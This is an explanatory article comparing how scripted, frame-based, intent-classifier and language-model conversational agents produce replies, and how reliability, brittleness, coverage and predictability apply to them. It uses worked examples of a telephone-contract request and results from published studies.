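# Reliability and Brittleness of Conversational Agents, from Scripted Dialogue Systems to Language Models

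## How conversational agents produce a reply

A conversational agent is a computer program that converses with a person in text or speech. Banks, airlines and telephone companies use them to answer customers. Phones and smart speakers have assistants that set alarms and play music, and since the early 2020s many people have used general-purpose agents, such as ChatGPT, for writing, study, programming and advice. The oldest famous example, ELIZA, dates from the mid-1960s. Programmers have since built conversational agents in several quite different ways. How an agent produces its reply largely determines where its mistakes can come from and who can find them.

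Most conversational agents use one of four designs: scripts of word patterns, menus and forms, classifiers that match each message to one of a fixed list of requests, and neural networks that compose the reply word by word. The same request can illustrate all four. A customer of a telephone company writes, "I want to end my phone contract."

### Pattern scripts

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA from a general engine, which takes sentences apart and reassembles them, and a script, which is a file of keywords and rules for one kind of conversation (Weizenbaum, 1966). He treated the script as data, separate from the program, so that another author could replace it without changing the engine. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly hands the patient's statements back as questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist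 can plausibly appear to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for saying it.

Weizenbaum printed the whole DOCTOR script, so anyone can work the customer's sentence, "I want to end my phone contract", through it by hand. The engine scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's keyword list. Some keywords have a rank: "computer" has 50, "name" has 15, "my" has 2, and "I", which has no number, counts as 0. During the scan, the engine also swaps first-person words for second-person ones, which turns the sentence into "you want to end your phone contract". Of the sentence's two keywords, "I" and "my", "my" has the higher rank, so the engine puts it at the top of a list called the keystack and uses it to form the reply.

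Each keyword has its own decomposition rules, which the engine tries in order. A decomposition rule is a template in which 0 stands for any number of words and a positive number stands for exactly that many. The first template under "my" requires a family word, such as "mother", somewhere after "your", so it fails here. The next template, (0 YOUR 0), matches and cuts the sentence into "you want to end", "your" and "phone contract". Each template has reassembly rules, which build the reply from the numbered pieces and some stock words. The first reassembly rule for this template is (YOUR 3), which puts the word "your" before the third piece, so the customer gets the reply YOUR PHONE CONTRACT.

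If the customer types the same sentence again, the reply changes because the engine keeps a counter for each template and uses all its reassembly rules before repeating any. The second attempt yields WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR PHONE CONTRACT. The fourth yields IS IT IMPORTANT TO YOU THAT YOUR PHONE CONTRACT, because that rule produces a grammatical sentence only when a verb follows the noun. Leaving out "my" changes the reply more, because "I want to end the contract" contains only the keyword "I". The first template for "I" matches "want" or "need", and its rules give WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT TO END THE CONTRACT. Once the engine has found a keyword, it deletes everything after the next comma or full stop. "Hello" is a keyword, so "Hello, I want to end my phone contract" receives HOW DO YOU DO, PLEASE STATE YOUR PROBLEM.

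A message such as "Cancel it" contains no keyword, so every script must have an entry named NONE, with remarks that fit anywhere. DOCTOR has four, including PLEASE GO ON and I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. Whenever the keyword "my" determines a reply, ELIZA also builds a second sentence from the same input and stores it. Under certain conditions, it later prints that sentence instead of a stock remark, such as EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR PHONE CONTRACT. Otherwise, as Weizenbaum noted, ELIZA discards its inputs.

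All the behaviour particular to DOCTOR is set by rules that a person can read. For *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) took an original printout of the code from Weizenbaum's archive, repaired it where parts were missing, and ran it on an emulated version of the old mainframe. The recovered code has a teaching mode that lets the user display and edit the rules during a conversation. In their demonstration, the user added a rule for "hi" and then typed "hi to all my friends". The program answered YOUR FRIENDS because "my" had a higher rank than the new keyword. The user raised the rank of "hi" to 9, typed the sentence again, and got the new rule's reply.

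Reading the script's rules is not always enough to predict a reply, though, because the reply also depends on the engine that runs the script. The recovered version of the engine lacks some features that the 1966 article describes, and with the published script it reproduced the article's famous conversation except in two places. It also crashes on numbers, as in "you are 999 today". Lane and colleagues found this fault by running the program and judged that reading the code alone would probably not have revealed it.

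### Menus and forms

ELIZA can keep a conversation going, but it cannot end a contract. To do that, a program must collect certain facts and then act on them. The simplest such program is a telephone menu. It is a decision tree in which each step has a fixed prompt and a fixed list of permitted answers, and each answer leads to another step. The customer presses 3 for contracts, presses 2 to end one, keys in an account number and presses 1 to confirm. The designer has set out every path in advance, so the program has to remember only where the customer is in the tree and what the customer has entered. It never uses the original sentence, because the customer has nowhere to say it.

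Lecture material in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Spoken Language Systems* arranges systems by who takes the initiative. They range from those in which the computer tightly controls the conversation ("Please say the departure city") to those in which the user says whatever comes to mind and the computer is passive. Mixed-initiative systems fall between these extremes and let either side direct the conversation. Most later designs aim for mixed initiative.

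An early step in this direction was GUS, a travel-planning program that Daniel Bobrow and colleagues published in 1977. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, credit it with introducing the frame. A frame is in effect a form. It consists of slots, each of which accepts a certain type of value, and each slot comes with a question that the program asks while the slot is empty. A frame for the telephone customer might look like this:

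| Slot | Type of value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | a number on the account | "Which number is the contract for?" |
| End date | a date | "When would you like it to end?" |
| Final bill | postal or e-mail address | "Where should we send the last bill?" |

In the simplest procedure for using a frame, the program asks questions until all the slots are full, queries a database or carries out the transaction, and reports the result in a prewritten sentence with gaps for the values. Unlike a menu, a frame lets the customer give information in any order. If a customer writes "I want to end my phone contract on 31 October", the program can fill the date slot and skip the question about the date.

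The frame also gives the program an explicit record of the conversation, called the dialogue state. In Jurafsky and Martin's definition, it includes the values of all the slots so far and the user's latest action, such as supplying a fact or asking for one. In their restaurant example, a user asks for somewhere cheaper, and the state records a price. The user then asks for Thai food downtown, which adds a cuisine and an area. When the user next asks "Where is it?", the program adds a request for an address and keeps everything already recorded. An engineer could print this record after every turn to see exactly what the program has stored.

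The tree or frame, the prewritten sentences and the code that connects them determine how this kind of system behaves. The company's staff can read all of these, but the customer sees only the prompts.

### Intent classifiers

Before it can use a form, the program has to work out which one the customer needs, and it can do this with handwritten patterns. Jurafsky and Martin's pattern for an alarm clock matches "wake me", "wake me up", "set an alarm", "set the alarm" and "get me up". The telephone company could write a similar pattern with "end my contract" and "cancel my plan", then add new phrases as customers used them.

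Intent-based systems use a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to assign each sentence to a category. The categories are called intents, and each stands for one request that the system can handle, such as ending a contract, reporting a fault or querying a bill. The designers list the intents, collect example sentences for each one (for ending a contract, "I want to end my phone contract", "how do I cancel" and "I'm switching to another company") and label them. Training adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until it labels these sentences correctly, in the hope that it will do the same for similar new ones.

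When a message arrives, the network computes a score for every intent on the list. Writing z_i for the score of intent i, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities of the listed intents always add up to one, so one intent usually ranks highest even when the message fits none of them. The usual safeguard is a confidence threshold. If the highest probability falls below it, the program sends a fallback message such as "Sorry, I didn't understand that", and sometimes offers a menu or a human agent.

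The same network, or a second one, fills the slots by labeling each word as the beginning of a slot value, the inside of one, or neither. In "end my contract on 31 October", "31" begins a date, "October" continues it, and the other words are outside any slot value. A further step converts the customer's wording into the format the database uses, so that "the end of the month" becomes a calendar date. Jurafsky and Martin add that many companies combine rules and machine learning for each of these steps.

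The dialogue manager then updates the dialogue state and applies a policy, a procedure for deciding whether to ask for a missing value, check something, answer, or act next. One policy compares a confidence score with several thresholds. Jurafsky and Martin describe it for speech systems, where the score is the recogniser's confidence in its own transcript, but a designer can also apply it to a classifier's output. If the thresholds are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, a message that scores 0.3 triggers the fallback. At 0.6 the program asks, "You would like to end your contract, is that correct?" At 0.8 it includes its interpretation in the next question ("When should the contract end?"), where the customer can object to it. Above 0.9 it goes ahead without checking. Asking outright makes mistakes easy to correct, but it is slow and awkward, so designers do not do it every time. They might still require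 it, whatever the score, for a step as hard to undo as ending a contract.

Once the system chooses an intent, it runs a procedure that programmers wrote for that intent. Here it might look up the contract, calculate any fee for leaving early, ask for confirmation and instruct the billing system. In most such products, the reply comes from a template. Some researchers have had a neural network write the sentence with placeholders, which the program then replaces with the real names and values so that the network doesn't have to supply them.

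According to Jurafsky and Martin, the GUS design dominated industry for more than thirty years and began to reach the public on a large scale around 2010, through phone assistants such as Apple's Siri. Amazon's Alexa and earlier versions of Google Assistant followed the same general plan. To add a service to Alexa, an outside company supplied a list of intents, the slots, and, for each intent, sample sentences and code to run.

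The behaviour of an intent-based system depends on its list of intents, labelled sentences, thresholds, procedures and trained weights. The team that maintains the system can read and understand all of these except the weights, which can be printed but are only a long list of numbers with no entry for "cancel". If the classifier sends a complaint about a bill to the contract-ending procedure, the team can add examples and retrain it, but there is no single rule to correct.

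### Neural generation

The systems described so far choose what to say from material that people prepared, but another line of work trained neural networks to compose the reply. The textbook chapter *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* divides programs for open-ended chat into rule-based systems, systems that retrieve a response from a stored collection, and encoder-decoder generators. The generators, known as sequence-to-sequence models, began to attract attention around 2015. An encoder turned the user's message into a list of numbers, and a decoder produced a reply from those numbers one word at a time. In *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google trained one such network on records of an IT help desk and another on film subtitles. Nobody wrote replies or listed intents for these networks, which learned only which words tended to follow which messages.

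Today's agents are based on large language models, which use the same word-by-word procedure on a far greater scale. Developers first train a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At that stage, the model continues text but does not reliably answer it. Given the customer's sentence, it might add a second complaint in the same voice, as on a web forum. Developers then teach the model to answer through instruction training, which uses examples of requests with good responses, people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and, in recent models, tasks whose results a program can check.

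The telephone company normally does none of this training. It rents or downloads a finished model and writes a system prompt, which is text placed before the customer's first message in every conversation. The prompt might say that the assistant works for the company, that customers in their first two years pay a fee to leave, and that the assistant should be polite and must not discuss competitors. The model receives the prompt in the same stream of tokens as the customer's words, although training has taught it to give the prompt more weight. An instruction in the prompt makes some continuations more probable and others less so, whereas a program either follows a line in a decision tree or never reaches it.

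The model takes in the prompt and the conversation so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the intent classifier, but with many thousands of options. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning in this way before the part that the customer sees.

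Picking the token usually involves chance. The program samples, meaning that it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the front-runners:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the reply so far is "To end your contract, please" and the only possible continuations are "call", with a score of 2, "reply", with 1, and "visit", with 0. At a temperature of 1, their rounded probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 they are 87, 12 and 2 per cent, and at 2 they are 51, 31 and 19 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100 per cent, so programmers treat a setting of zero as always choosing that token, though some variation can remain in practice. At ordinary settings, two customers who send the same sentence may get different replies,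 and a different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

Like ELIZA, a model that only writes text cannot end a contract. To allow this, the company gives the model descriptions of functions it may use, such as one that looks up a contract and another that terminates it on a given date. Instead of replying to the customer's sentence in the ordinary way, the model may then generate a short structured text that names the look-up function and the customer's number. The surrounding software recognises this text, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, for example that the minimum term ends in March. The model might then tell the customer about the fee and ask whether to proceed. If the customer agrees, the model can generate a call to the terminating function. In the simplest version, no one writes down the order of these steps, which depends on what the model generates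 at each turn. There is also no separate dialogue state like the one in GUS unless the company builds it. The conversation text serves as the record of what the customer wants, and the model processes it afresh for each reply.

The behaviour of a language-model agent therefore depends on the model's weights, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the sampling settings and any documents that the software inserts into the conversation. The company deploying the agent can read all of these except the weights. For many commercial models, only the developer has the weights. Anyone can download the weights of some other models, but they consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can look up in them what the agent will say to a customer who wants to leave. If the developer updates a rented model under the same name, the company may not notice the change.

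Few deployed products use only one design. An intent-based assistant may fall back on a menu, and a form-filling system may use a trained network to pick out dates. In hybrid agents, a language model interprets the customer's sentence and words the reply, while ordinary code calculates the fee and determines whether the contract can end. When such a product tells a customer something false about ending a contract, the fault may lie in a rule, a labelled example, a prompt or a model weight, and the customer cannot tell which from the reply.

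## What reliability, brittleness and predictability mean

People can look for the faulty rule or prompt only after they decide that the agent failed, which depends on what it was supposed to do. Engineers defined reliability for other kinds of software decades ago, and their definition also applies to conversational agents, though with one serious difficulty.

### Reliability

The standard definition of reliability, which Lyu gives in the *Introduction* to a handbook of software reliability engineering, is the probability that software operates without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. A reliability figure therefore means little without its period and conditions. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Software reliability*, gives the example of a system with a reliability of 0.96 over one week of use by an expert. If every week carried the same independent risk,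 the chance of a year without failure would be 0.96^52, or about 12 per cent. The weekly figure might be quite different for a beginner.

This is because software does not wear out. A failure, as IEEE's *Software Reliability* explains, reflects a fault that was in the code from the moment someone wrote it, and a particular input or condition triggers it. Users who never supply that input never see the failure. Engineers therefore describe how people use a system by its operational profile, which lists the operations it can carry out and the probability of each. If operation i makes up a share p_i of all use and fails with probability f_i, the reliability of a single use is

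R = 1 − Σ_i p_i f_i

Lyu allows engineers to count in program runs or transactions instead of hours, and for an agent the natural unit is the conversation. Suppose that 70 per cent of the telephone company's customers ask about bills, 20 per cent report faults and 10 per cent want to end a contract. If the agent fails on 1 per cent of the billing questions, 5 per cent of the fault reports and 20 per cent of the requests to end a contract, its reliability is 96.3 per cent. Then the company raises its prices, and now 40 per cent of customers ask about bills, 10 per cent report faults and 50 per cent want to end a contract. Reliability drops to 89.1 per cent, although the program has not changed.

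Failure is harder to define for open conversation than for a scripted system. Lyu gives two standards for it. The output can depart from the written specification, or from what users take to be correct. The first standard works for a scripted system. If option 3 is specified to lead to contracts and a caller who presses 3 hears about bills, the menu has failed, and a tester can check every branch this way. Open conversation mostly has no such specification. Anthony Bucci, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, contrasts a calculator, which has a well-defined set of uses and expected behaviours, with chatbots built on language models, whose uses are open-ended and unspecified.

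When a customer writes, "I want to end my phone contract," two sensible managers could disagree about whether the agent should mention that the minimum term runs out in three weeks, or whether it should offer a cheaper plan first. They would then disagree about whether a given reply was a failure. The company can specify some requirements, such as that the fee must match the one in the billing system and that the agent must not cancel anything without confirmation. For the rest, measuring reliability depends on somebody's judgement of the replies.

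Even a complete specification would not fully settle what counts as a failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define failure by what a system is meant to do, not by its written specification. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification was wrong. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only from its consequences. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) similarly argues that a mathematical proof of a program's correctness does not guarantee that the program will do what people intend. For a conversational agent, then, reliability is how dependably it does what it should under the conditions in which people use it, and someone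 has to decide what it should do.

### Brittleness

Researchers in the 1980s complained that expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from a specialist's knowledge, were brittle. McCarthy (1984) wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that nearly all of them lacked abilities that any ordinary person has, which made them "brittle". He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

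McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It was a restricted conversational agent that asked questions in English and accepted single words or standard phrases as answers. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts. But its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, and had no representation of illness or death. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

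In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd quoted McCarthy's complaint and described brittleness as what happens when a program meets problems its builders did not foresee. They explained that when a doctor's specialist knowledge runs out, the doctor falls back on more general knowledge, then perhaps on an analogy from a remote field, such as treating the disease as an enemy to contain, but an expert system had nothing to fall back on. Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a very large store of general knowledge that his team planned to build over the following decade. It would include facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. Thirty years later, when neural networks dominated the field, Lenat still believed they would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes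 to Work* (2016).

McCarthy and Lenat were concerned with problems outside a program's scope, but researchers now also call an agent brittle if it fails after a trivial change to a task well within its scope. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fails because a database returns its columns differently. Brittleness in this broader sense is abrupt failure after a small change in the input or a small departure from the expected conditions. Its opposite, robustness, is maintaining performance when the wording, format or surroundings change but the task does not.

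Brittleness is different from low coverage, though the two are easily confused. Coverage is the share of users' actual requests that an agent can handle. An agent that deals only with bills, and passes everyone else to a member of staff with a note of what they wanted, has low coverage but is hardly brittle. Coherence is different from both and means keeping to the facts, commitments and persona already established in a conversation. An agent can answer each message sensibly in isolation and still quote the same customer two different leaving fees.

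### Open and silent failure

When a doctor entered a bacterium discovered after MYCIN was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, the program printed "unrecognized response". This was an open failure. The doctor learned nothing about the infection but knew to look elsewhere. The cholera advice was a silent failure, a wrong reply that looks like a correct one. Only a doctor who already knew how to treat cholera would notice the error.

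Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish signalled from unsignalled failures, but they use "silent failure" only for a system that delivers no output at all. They add that the mechanism for detecting failures can also raise false alarms. An intent-based system does this when it apologises for not understanding a message that it classified correctly but with a score below the threshold. Raising the threshold turns some unsignalled failures into signalled ones but causes more false alarms.

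A plain failure rate doesn't distinguish open failures from silent ones. Suppose one agent fails openly in 10 conversations out of 100 and another fails silently in 4. Suppose also that an open failure makes the customer wait a few minutes for a person. If a silent failure does more than two and a half times as much harm as that wait, the agent that fails more often does less damage overall. A customer who ended the wrong contract because of a silent failure would probably judge the harm to be much greater than that.

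Both older designs and language models can fail openly or silently. ELIZA's PLEASE GO ON concealed the fact that no keyword had matched, and a classifier that scores the wrong intent at 0.95 will start the wrong procedure without warning. A language model can fail openly by generating "I don't know". Still, associating silent failure with language models has some basis. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) contrasts conventional software, which produces well-defined error messages, with language models, whose tolerance of faulty input it calls implicit and unpredictable. A language model usually gives some reply even to a muddled instruction.

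### Four test cases

Predictability is how well a user, a developer or the agent itself can tell in advance where the agent will fail. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For predictability, they focus on the agent itself and ask whether its stated confidence matches its results. Repeatability is giving the same outcome for the same input under the same conditions. A deterministic program is completely repeatable because its output depends only on its input and its stored state.

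Writers often conflate these notions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes traditional programs as deterministic and therefore predictable, and agents built on language models as less deterministic, less predictable and generally undependable. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) treats the possibility of different outputs from a repeated query as unpredictability. Four simple cases, two of which are not agents, show how the notions differ.

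A telephone menu could work perfectly to its specification and still fail most callers. If 30 of every 100 callers want something on the menu, all 30 get it, and the other 70 hang up, then the menu makes no errors but gives only 30 per cent of callers what they wanted. The difference comes from coverage, since the menu doesn't offer what the other 70 want. The menu is also predictable, because anyone who reads its tree can tell in advance which callers it will fail.

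An agent that handles every kind of request and fails at random in one conversation out of 1,000 is far more useful than the menu, but nobody can predict which conversation will go wrong. Another agent might fail equally often, but always and only when a customer wants to transfer a contract to a relative. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can tell these two agents apart by accuracy alone. They hold that a system that fails in expected ways is preferable even to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That seems right when somebody acts on the knowledge, for instance by sending all transfers to staff. If nobody does, a customer who wants a transfer is worse off with the predictable agent, because trying again never helps.

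A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, turns the customer's sentence into the same 64 characters every time, and adding a full stop to the sentence typically changes about 60 of them. The function is deterministic and works as intended, yet a person cannot predict its output for a new sentence without running the calculation. A language model set always to pick the top-scoring token could likewise give repeatable replies to sentences someone has tried and unpredictable replies to new ones. The hash function is not brittle, because its output is supposed to change when the text does. Sensitivity to small changes is brittleness only when a small change turns a right reply into a wrong one.

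Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but 600 throws will give about 100 sixes, and the count will fall between 82 and 118 roughly 95 per cent of the time. If an agent's failures were independent and had the same one-in-six chance, the company running it could work out how many staff it needed to handle the complaints. Real agents are harder to predict because their failure rate, unlike the odds of a die, can't be worked out from their shape. The company has to estimate it from tests, and the estimate holds only while the model and the mix of requests stay the same.

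| Case | Same input, same outcome? | Does what it should? | What a person can foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Yes | Yes, for the requests it lists | Every outcome, from the tree |
| Agent with rare random failures | No | In 999 conversations out of 1,000 | The rate, once someone has measured it |
| Hash function | Yes | Yes | Nothing about a new input without running it |
| Fair die | No | Yes, as a way of choosing fairly | The odds, but not the next throw |

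Determinism, reliability and predictability are therefore separate properties. The table lacks a deterministic program that does its job badly, but the recovered ELIZA engine, which crashes on numbers, is an example. Determinism helps engineers reproduce a failure and study it, though less in practice than one might expect. Avižienis and colleagues report that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that engineers can find them very hard to trigger again because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

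### The claim that language models traded brittleness for unpredictability

Many descriptions of the move from scripts to language models present it as an exchange. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on a digital assistant for civil rights archives, calls rule-based chatbots predictable within their designed scope but poor at novel questions, and calls those built on language models flexible but liable to hallucinate, which means to generate false statements that sound right. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) finds rule-based systems often too rigid and pure inference by a model too unreliable. Stated as an argument, the claim that language models traded brittleness for unpredictability needs five premises:

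1. Scripted and intent-based systems are brittle.
2. People can predict where those systems will fail.
3. Language-model agents are much less brittle.
4. People are worse at predicting where language-model agents will fail.
5. The gain in flexibility is what causes the loss of predictability.

Showing that the older systems were brittle requires a record of what users asked, how much of it the system covered, and what happened to the requests it didn't cover. The designers' sample sentences are not adequate evidence, because they wrote them with the system in mind. If most of the uncovered requests ended in a clear handover to a person, the problem was limited coverage rather than brittleness.

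Being able to read a script does not mean that people can predict its failures. To test whether they can, the maintainers could list beforehand the messages they expect the system to mishandle, and someone could compare the list with what happens. They would probably do well with a short menu, though ELIZA's crash is a reason not to assume this of every small program. Without such a test, there is little reason to assume that they can predict the failures of an intent classifier, whose weights nobody can interpret.

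To show that language-model agents are less brittle than scripted ones, experimenters would have to give both the same tasks in many wordings, add some requests that neither design team had prepared for, and score whether the outcome was right. A fluent reply to an odd request is not enough, because silent failures also produce fluent replies. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* contradicts the idea that these agents are less brittle, claiming that trivial changes in phrasing can dramatically alter a model's response. The studies it cites for this date from 2021 and 2023, so the claim needs checking on current models.

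"Unpredictable" can mean that an agent's replies vary, which repeated runs can show. It can also mean that nobody can tell which requests will go wrong, and testing that takes a forecast made under the same rules as for the scripts. Hallucination is not evidence of either. If an agent invented a figure every time a customer asked about leaving fees and made no other mistakes, its owners could predict exactly which requests would go wrong.

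Even if all four comparisons came out as the claim predicts, they would only show two differences between generations of software. A trade requires that improving one property made the other worse. A direct test would take a single task and vary how much the language model decides, from the phrasing alone to every action, measuring brittleness and predictability at each setting. If some setting improved one without harming the other, "trade" would be the wrong word. The system in *Medication counseling with large language models* falls somewhere in the middle of that range. It divides the work among several model-driven agents with tools, to balance inferred and rule-based output. It could still skip a step when a conversation departed from the specification, and its developers warn of considerable risk in deploying it without further supervision. Using this system to test for a trade would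 require comparing it with a fully scripted version and an unconstrained one on the same conversations.

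## Requests the designers did not foresee

Any agent that accepts free text will receive requests its designers did not foresee. For example, a customer might write to a telephone company, "My mother has died. I need to stop her contract, but I want to keep her voicemail greeting." The company's designers planned for cancellations, but probably not for requests to save a greeting.

To measure an agent's coverage, the company has to sample real messages, have people sort them, and count how many the agent could have handled, because coverage cannot be worked out from the length of a menu or intent list. Even at 90 per cent coverage, one customer in ten will make a request the agent cannot handle, and may get a clear refusal, a wrong answer or a procedure they never asked for.

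### Falling through a script

A telephone menu cannot take the request about the greeting. If the caller presses an unlisted key, the menu repeats its options until the caller hangs up or a rule transfers the call to a person. This wastes the caller's time, but the caller can tell that the request has failed.

Scripts that look for keywords are more likely to fail silently, because a request the designers did not foresee can still contain one of the keywords. ELIZA's DOCTOR script has a rule for "my" followed by a family word, so "My mother has died" gets the reply TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, which might be acceptable in therapy. A telephone company's pattern for "stop" and "contract" would also match the customer's message and start an ordinary cancellation, which might delete the greeting along with the account.

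### Deciding that a message fits no intent

Researchers call a message out of scope when it fits none of a classifier's intents. Atuhurra, Kamigaito and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems*, define the term relative to the designers' list of intents, so the same sentence can move in or out of scope when the list changes. Out-of-scope requests can also closely resemble those in scope. One dataset they describe keeps 50 of 77 banking intents and treats requests for the other 27, which are similar in meaning, as out of scope.

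A confidence threshold catches unknown messages only to the extent that they score lower than known ones. In practice the scores overlap. Suppose that 900 messages fit an intent and 100 do not, and that the classifier ranks the right intent first for all 900. With invented but plausible scores, three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Known requests refused, out of 900 | Unknown requests accepted, out of 100 |
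|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 12 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 turns away 45 more customers whom the agent could have helped and stops 25 wrong procedures. That is worthwhile if a wrong procedure does more than 1.8 times as much harm as needlessly turning a customer away. Raising it again to 0.9 turns away another 117 and stops only 23 wrong procedures, so a wrong procedure would have to be about five times as harmful. The best threshold therefore probably differs between a question about opening hours and a request to end a contract.

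Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, measured how well classifiers cope with real overlap. Their dataset, now known as CLINC150, contains 22,500 short requests that paid online workers wrote for 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking, travel and cooking. For each intent, the researchers used 100 requests to train the classifiers, 20 to adjust them and 30 to test them.

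The dataset also has 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", that match none of the 150 intents. Some came from workers who tried to express a listed intent but missed it, and others from prompts on topics outside the list. The researchers kept 1,000 of these for testing. Because these requests resemble the known ones in style and often in subject, they are a more realistic test than messages borrowed from an unrelated dataset.

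Larson and colleagues compared thresholds with two other methods. One trains the classifier on a 151st category of unknown requests. The other first uses a separate classifier to sort known requests from unknown ones. The most accurate classifier on known requests was BERT, a neural network already trained to fill in missing words, which Larson's team trained further on the intents. They also tested Rasa and Google's DialogFlow, two products that companies used to build agents.

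| Classifier and method | Known requests classified correctly | Unknown requests detected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra category | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| DialogFlow, extra category | 91.7% | 14.0% |
| DialogFlow, threshold | 90.8% | 26.7% |
| Rasa, extra category with 250 training examples instead of 100 | 90.9% | 66.0% |

The last row has the best detection rate in the study. A separate classifier placed in front of BERT detected at most 46.5 per cent.

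With a threshold, BERT missed 477 of the 1,000 unknown requests. If the telephone company's agent had these rates and a coverage of 90 per cent, the 900 known requests in every 1,000 messages would cause about 34 errors and the 100 unknown ones about 48. A company that tested its classifier only on the listed intents would miss more than half of these errors.

Using a large language model as the classifier does not necessarily close this gap. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), classifiers based on BERT were the best at detecting unknown requests, though the weakest on known ones. The large language models detected unknown requests better when given a shorter list of intents, so a company that lengthens the list to cover more requests may make the remaining unknown ones harder to detect.

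### Asking the customer

When several intents are plausible, the agent can ask the customer which one is right. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, developed a method for deciding when to ask and which options to offer. It needs a set of n labelled messages that the classifier has not seen in training. For each one, the method computes

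s = 1 − p(true intent)

which is large when the classifier gave the right intent a low probability. The designer chooses a tolerable error rate, α, sorts the n values of s from smallest to largest, and takes the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that value is q, the method keeps every intent with a probability of at least 1 − q whenever a new message arrives.

With 99 labelled messages and α = 0.1, the position is 90. If the 90th value is 0.8, the method keeps every intent that scores at least 0.2. If a message scores 0.45 for ending a contract, 0.35 for changing a plan and less than 0.1 for any other intent, the method keeps the first two, and the agent asks, "Would you like to end your contract or change your plan?" If only one intent is left, the agent goes ahead with it. If more than seven are left, the agent asks the customer to rephrase or hands the conversation to a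 member of staff.

The method guarantees that the options include the right intent for at least a share 1 − α of messages, on average, provided that new messages resemble the labelled ones. It narrowed 97 per cent of the known requests in CLINC150 to a single intent. On Dutch messages from a bank, it met its target of 90 per cent, but narrowed only a quarter of the messages it accepted to a single intent. Its questions offered about three and a half options on average, and it rejected 11 per cent of messages as too ambiguous. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers and targets differed, but it suggests that messages from real customers can be much harder to classify than those workers wrote for the benchmark.

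The guarantee does not help the customer who wants the greeting, because her intent is not on the list. The agent would ask her to choose between wrong options unless the designers had added "none of these". Den Hengst and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect unknown requests. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of unknown requests detected with the share of detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. On CLINC150, the basic method scored 0.07, and tuning it on unknown requests from the same dataset raised the score to 0.91. Designers seldom have such a good sample of the requests they did not foresee, and the tuned settings would make the agent ask more and longer questions.

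### Voice assistants and health questions

Phone assistants could set an alarm or find a restaurant, but people also told them about pain, abuse and thoughts of suicide. In *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health*, Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016) put nine such statements and questions to 77 agents on 68 phones. Each agent was Apple's Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice or Microsoft's Cortana. The researchers repeated each statement or question until no new answers appeared, then judged whether the agent recognised the problem, replied respectfully and referred the user to a specific source of help. They counted a plain web search as a failure on all three.

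The four agents handled some requests but not others, and users could not have guessed which. Siri and Google Now answered "I want to commit suicide" with a helpline number, while Cortana ran a web search. Cortana gave a hotline number in response to "I was raped", but Siri replied that it did not know what the user meant. None of the four recognised "I was beaten up by my husband". S Voice once answered "My head hurts" with "It's on your shoulders." Siri directed people to emergency services and nearby hospitals for a heart attack, but did the same for a sore foot.

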